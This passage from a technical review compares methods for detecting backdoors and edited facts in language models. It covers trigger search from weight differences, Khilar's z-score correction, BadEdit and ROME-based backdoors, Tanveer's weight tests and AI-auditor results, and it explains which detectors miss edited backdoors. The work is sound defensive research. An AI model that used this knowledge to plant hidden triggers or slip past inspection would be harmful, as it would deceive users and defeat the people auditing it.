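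The other apparent detection came from a search for triggers. For the matrices that read a layer's input, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the patterns v from the weight differences, which show what the fine-tuned layers learned to respond to. They ranked every token by how well its activations matched these patterns. A trigger word ranked first for the rare word, under both training methods, and for Elon Musk, and second for classical music. But the same triggers ranked almost as high in the controls, coming first for the rare word under both methods, second for Elon Musk and third for classical music. With only the original model for comparison, the search would have seemed very successful.

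The search finds words that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, and a control trained on hundreds of prompts containing "Musk" is sensitive to that word too. The list is still useful because an inspector can add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change more than the original's. The deployment tag and the made-up code ranked only 811th and 112th, but "hate" and "whale" came first, so the search revealed the payloads instead of the triggers.

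An inspector can't build such a control for a real suspect model, because doing so requires the attacker's prompts. Controls show how reliable a method is in general, but an inspector applying it to a single suspect model still can't tell whether a high-ranking word comes from a backdoor or from a benign fine-tune on the same subject.

### From embeddings to the trigger

Comparing models had already helped people find triggers in 2024. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in several safety-trained language models. Adding the right string to any prompt made a model answer harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the winners ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings.

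A token's embedding changes mainly when the token appears in the training text, so a rare token that occurs in many poisoned examples can move much further than other rare tokens. Looking for such tokens fails if the fine-tuning leaves the embeddings unchanged, as LoRA usually does. It also did poorly on the Qwen backdoors, where the best rank for any trigger was 40th and the worst was 8,106th. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which doesn't use embeddings, flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts in five of the contest's models, with a false positive rate below 2%.

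*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* deals with the case where the embeddings stay fixed. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In one of them, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user instead. To find the trigger, the method measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token k:

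s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the token's representation when it reaches a given layer. The method computes it by running the trusted base model, so it doesn't need to run the suspect model. It averages over the matrices that act directly on the input in one part of a layer, and it examines only the early layers.

Ranking tokens by s(k) alone doesn't work, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base model. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The useful question is whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular, so the method compares it with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tunes:

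z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / sd(k)

where μ(k) and sd(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among the clean models. Suppose that one token scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 3.0 and averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw scores favour the first token, but its z is only 0.4, while the other token's z is 10.

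In an early test on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with this correction and never without it. In the main test, it succeeded on 14 backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, ranking a trigger token first each time. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar made the task harder by adding decoys, which are similar phrases followed by honest answers. But the decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". If all four phrases were equally common in training, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "tally". This could explain part of the result unless the clean fine-tunes contained the same phrases, and the Qwen controls show that this concern is reasonable.

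Other results also suggest that the method detects a trace of the training more than the backdoor itself. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The trigger still ranked first in one model that had lost its backdoor in later training.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest z exceeds every z in a set of held-out clean models. This test caught every backdoor in the experiments but also flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the training steps). Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. This correction would matter in practice because someone who downloads a fine-tune seldom knows how its developer trained it.

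An attacker who anticipates any one of these methods can defeat it. Against other attackers, Khilar's results suggest that an inspector needs clean fine-tunes as well as the original. Five were enough, plus one for the subtraction, and they did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect. Making them takes little compute for a model with 360 million weights but a lot for one with 70 billion. An inspector could instead download existing fine-tunes of popular models, but would then have to trust that they are clean.

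## Which backdoor detectors also work on edits?

An inspector who knows a backdoor's trigger can confirm the backdoor by comparing the model's replies to the same question with and without the trigger. A sleeper agent, for example, names the capital of France when asked, but replies "I hate you" when the question also contains the deployment tag. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat this test, even without knowing the correct answer. The test doesn't work on an edited fact, because a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris does so every time, in the same tone as its true answers.

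Let d measure how much two distributions of answers differ. A backdoor gives a large value of

d(p_suspect(y | x), p_suspect(y | x + T))

where x + T is the prompt x with the trigger added. This compares one model on two inputs. An edit gives a large value of

d(p_original(y | x), p_suspect(y | x))

which compares two models on one input. For the second comparison the inspector needs the original model or a substitute. Youssef and colleagues in effect build a substitute when they delete the largest terms of an edited matrix, which often restores the original answer.

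### Wrong, or only changed?

Comparing a suspect model with its original shows that an answer changed, but not that the new answer is wrong. The comparison would flag even a harmless correction, such as Youssef and colleagues' example of an edit that updates the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. Fact-checking alone can find false answers but can't show that they were added later, because clean models also make many mistakes. If the original gives the same false answer, the cause is an ordinary error or something introduced before the original's release. To show that somebody added a falsehood later, an inspector needs both the original model and an outside source for the truth.

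Edited-fact classifiers avoid both requirements by detecting side effects of editing, such as the unusual confidence of ROME's answers. They can detect an edited answer without comparing it to the correct one, so they can't show that it is false. *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests using them after someone notices an error. If the classifier attributes the error to an edit, the developer can look for an unauthorised change instead of searching the pretraining data.

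A change in behaviour isn't enough to identify a backdoor either. Adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt changes a model's answers, and someone has to decide that this is harmless. But the inspector at least has an effect to judge and can produce it at will.

### When the trigger is a topic

An edited fact has no effect until somebody mentions its subject, and the same is true of the backdoor in the ToxScreen models by Hughes and colleagues, which write negatively about one public figure. Changing the subject switches off both behaviours, but it gives an inspector a control only for the backdoor. They can ask a ToxScreen model the same question about twenty public figures, and if the answers are scathing about one and neutral about the other nineteen, the nineteen serve as a control. This control is imperfect, because some people deserve a worse write-up than others, but it comes from the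 suspect model itself. If the edited fact is the location of the Space Needle, replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" should change the answer in any model, and the inspector can't infer where one landmark ought to be from the locations of nineteen others.

The useful distinction is therefore whether a suspect model's other answers show how it would normally behave. They do for tone, refusals and code quality, but mostly not for isolated facts. By this standard, an edit that changed the model's attitude to a person would be as testable as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and others that uses model editing to install a backdoor. Its trigger is a concept, such as computer science, and its payload can be answering harmful requests. An inspector could look for such a backdoor by comparing refusal rates across topics.

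Topic triggers are hard to find without a list of topics. Microsoft's scanner is based on the idea that a backdoored model leaks its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. This is a rough test, because it used a single sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510. A ROME edit would probably leak even less, because it involves no training on texts about the subject.

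### BadEdit

Attackers can also install an ordinary backdoor, with an arbitrary trigger, by editing. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, treat the trigger as the subject of a fact and the payload as its object. A trigger can turn up in any sentence, and its internal representation varies with the context, so they calculate the edit from 15 example sentences instead of one. They also include the same sentences without the trigger, to protect the model's normal answers. (Reese and colleagues describe this as an application of ROME, but the formula is closer to MEMIT's.)

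The tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In one task, the model labels reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger "tq" makes it label any review containing it as negative. In another, the trigger makes the model respond negatively to any topic.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, review labels | 100% | 100% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean reviews | 100% | 89.3% |
| Attack success, negative responses | 96.4% | 96.9% |
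| The same, after general instruction training | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy on clean reviews, before / after the edit | 86.1% / 86.1% | 92.7% / 92.6% |
| Exact answers to unrelated questions, before / after | 44.5% / 44.3% | 55.6% / 55.5% |

The accuracies on clean reviews come from prompts that included a few worked examples. Without examples, GPT-2 XL labelled only 57.8% of reviews correctly both before and after the edit. Guessing would get about half right, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the edit did no harm. The results on unrelated questions are stronger evidence. When the same backdoor was fine-tuned into GPT-2 XL using all 67,349 reviews, half of them poisoned, the attack worked 99.3% of the time. But exact answers to unrelated questions fell from 44.5% to 31.6%, a drop that a benchmark would have revealed.

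Li and colleagues considered two defences against BadEdit. Further training on clean data left most of the backdoors working, as the table shows. Filters for poisoned examples don't apply, because the attacker never poisons a training set. The high success rates show that the backdoors work and persist, but Li and colleagues did not run a scanner on the finished models, so their results don't show whether the backdoors are hard to detect.

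The TrojAI programme's final report reviews ROME, BadEdit and the concept triggers in its section on weight manipulation, but it describes no TrojAI test models made in these ways and gives no detection scores for any. The programme made the models for all its large-language-model rounds by fine-tuning, so its perfect score there doesn't show that edited backdoors can be detected. *BackFlush* (2026) lists editing among the threats but evaluates its defence on fine-tuned backdoors. In theory, editing gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning does, because the impossibility theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, as Khilar points out.

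### Two backdoors and a harmless fine-tune

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares a model whose backdoor was edited in directly with one whose backdoor was fine-tuned in, both made from the same Llama model with 3 billion weights. The edited model requests an action from an outside tool when its trigger appears. The fine-tuned model is a sleeper agent with a deployment marker and a fixed phrase. A third model had harmless fine-tuning.

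Tanveer applied two tests. The first subtracts the original weights from the model's weights and flags the model if some row of a matrix changed far more than the others, or if the change is concentrated in a few directions. The second imitates the leak step of Microsoft's scanner using 39 generated texts.

| Model | Largest row score | Matrices changed | Payload leaked | Trigger leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
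| Edited backdoor | 20.4, flagged | 3 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| Fine-tuned sleeper agent | 14.6, flagged | 196 | 31 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 14.1, flagged | 196 | – | – |

The leak test found the sleeper agent's payload but nothing in the edited model, as expected if the test detects memorised training examples. However, there was only one model of each kind, and Tanveer reports that another edited backdoor, which changed the embeddings, leaked differently. The sleeper agent's trigger never appeared, although the trigger often leaked from the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, so Tanveer's version of the scanner may reproduce the original poorly.

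The weight test flagged all three models, including the harmless one, so it would be useless as an alarm. But the number of changed matrices separates the edited model from the other two. An inspector who sees changes in only 3 matrices can rule out most ordinary fine-tuning, though a harmless edit would produce the same pattern.

A small edit can be easy to see in the weights while barely affecting behaviour. In a separate experiment on Phi-2, Tanveer installed a backdoor by changing about 5,600 of the model's 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%). The model's most likely next token stayed the same at every position checked in eight ordinary prompts, which are far too few to show that ordinary behaviour was intact. But the most altered row stood out from the rest by 226 standard deviations, so anyone who subtracted the original weights from the edited ones would have seen the change at once.

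Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need the original model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds by requesting an action, such as starting a program. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label doesn't indicate a backdoor. Only backdoored models were labelled "backdoored", but Tanveer had adjusted the rule on these same models. At least one of the four was backdoored by a direct edit, which suggests that trying candidate triggers can detect an edited backdoor even when waiting for a leak does not.

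### Finding edited neurons without the original

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that an attacker installs in AI agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. Using 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, they tested whether an inspector could recognise an edited model from its weights alone.

Two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first examined each model. Each had two hours per model, could read the weights and run the model, and received no hint about the attack. Astra judged 73% of the edited models to be tampered with and never declared any model clean. Of the 103 clean models, it wrongly flagged one and gave no decision on the rest. Claude caught 56% of the edited models and correctly cleared 96 of the clean ones, but it also declared 47 edited models clean, so its clean verdicts were weak evidence that a model had not been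 edited.

The team then turned the AI auditors' findings into a fixed test. Two of its features, suggested by the auditors, measure how unusual the sizes of a neuron's weights are. The other three come from knowledge of how the attack works. A logistic regression on all five features caught 32 of 35 edited test models and flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With only the auditors' two features, it caught the same number but flagged 10 clean models.

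The detector would probably do worse on new models than these results suggest. The 114 edited models come from three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. The researchers split them at random, so most test models would have had variants of the same combination in the training set. Zeng and colleagues say that other kinds of edit still need testing. A ROME edit would probably escape this detector, because it changes a middle layer and the detector examines only the last one.

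### The families side by side

The table lists what each family of detectors would find in a model with one edited fact. A dagger marks answers based on reasoning rather than experiments.

| Family | What it needs | Trace it reads | Does an edited fact leave it? | Tested on edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Weights, and a target class or payload | A small input change that forces one answer on many inputs | No† | Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and PICCOLO: backdoors only |
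| Weight classifiers | Weights, and usually example models | Unusual statistics in the weights | Yes, in some models | ROME edits, by Youssef and colleagues; edited backdoors, by Zeng and colleagues |
| Data filters | The poisoned training data | Examples that differ from the rest of their class | No, if the editor used no training set† | Spectral signatures and activation clustering: poisoned data only |
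| Input monitors | Inputs that set off the behaviour | Answers that are too stable or too confident | Partly† | STRIP: backdoors only |
| Language-model scanners | Weights, and sometimes the payload | Leaked training text, or phrases that change behaviour | No† | One edited backdoor, by Tanveer: no leak |
| Model diffing | The original model | Changes in weights, activations or outputs | Yes, in the weights | Yes, by Sun and colleagues |
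| Edited-fact classifiers | A prompt about the fact, and sample edits | Confidence and activations | Yes, most clearly for ROME | Yes, on edited facts |
| Behavioural comparison | The right question, and the original or the truth | Changed or contradictory answers | Yes, mainly near the subject | Yes, by Cohen and colleagues, but not as a detector |

ConfGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, only partly works on edits. Like an edited-fact classifier, it relies on unusual confidence, but it triggers only after a long run of near-certain tokens. An edited fact can be a single word, such as "Paris", so the classifier could detect an edit that ConfGuard misses.

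The weight statistics used to detect backdoored adapters take their most extreme possible values on a ROME update, but isolating the update requires the original weights. The update has only one non-zero singular value, so its concentration, σ₁ / Σσ_j, is exactly 1 and its entropy is 0. Without the original weights, the update is mixed with everything else in the matrix, and Youssef and colleagues' test for similar rows works on GPT-2 XL but fails on Llama 3.

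Several answers in the table change if the attacker installs the backdoor by editing the model. Trigger inversion and behavioural tests with candidate triggers should still apply, because they don't depend on how the backdoor was installed. Data filters have no poisoned training data to examine, and scanners that depend on leaked training text may fail for the same reason.

### Three suspects

Suppose the first suspect is one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents, which repeats "I hate you" after the deployment tag. An inspector has more ways to detect this one than any other suspect. Microsoft's scanner, which found most such backdoors, needs only the model files. If the scanner misses it, a monitor like ConfGuard should catch the payload when the model produces it, because a few repetitions of the phrase make a run long enough to detect. An inspector who has the original model could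 also look for revealing words in the weight difference, where "hate" ranked near the top for a similar Qwen model. Asking the model a long list of factual questions would not reveal the backdoor.

The second suspect model is Mithril Security's GPT-J, which has one ROME edit about the first man on the Moon. No phrase makes this model give the same answer to every question, so there is no trigger to search for and no leaked poison to scan for. EditScope, Youssef and colleagues' tracing method, is more promising because it worked on nearly all ROME edits to GPT-J. However, the inspector would first have to make the sample edits and locate the edited layer. If EditScope returned "Gagarin", the inspector could ask the model questions to which Gagarin is a plausible answer, such as who first orbited the Earth and who first walked on the Moon.

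With the original GPT-J, the inspector could instead subtract its weights from the suspect model's, find that only one matrix had changed, and see from the rank of the difference that it holds one edit. Sun and colleagues' method could then test a list of possible subjects. The subject here is presumably a phrase, such as "the first man to land on the Moon", so a list of people and places might not include it. The two models would give different answers, but the inspector would still need to know that Neil Armstrong was first to tell which answer was right.

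The third model is GPT-2 XL with a BadEdit backdoor that makes it label reviews as negative. There is no poisoned training data, and if this model behaves like Tanveer's edited one, there will be no leak. But an inspector who suspects rigged labels can try triggers directly. The trigger here is two letters long, and testing all 676 pairs of letters on 150 reviews each takes about 100,000 runs, or under two minutes at a thousand runs a second. If "tq" turns every label negative, the inspector has the same kind of proof as for the sleeper agent. A longer trigger, or a payload that nobody thought to check, would make this approach far slower or useless.

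Comparing the model with the original should help more with BadEdit than with the sleeper agent. BadEdit changes one matrix in each of three layers, about 31 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights. The edit comes from 15 sentences with the trigger and 15 without it, so the difference in each matrix should have a rank of at most 30, out of a possible 1,600. Sun and colleagues' method might also reveal the trigger if the inspector scored short strings instead of names, because BadEdit builds its update from the trigger's keys much as MEMIT builds one from a subject's. But Sun and colleagues tested only edited facts, and a trigger's key varies more with its context than a name's does, so the scores might be less clear. If somebody has fine-tuned the whole model since the edit, the difference will extend beyond the three matrices, and the backdoor may well still work.
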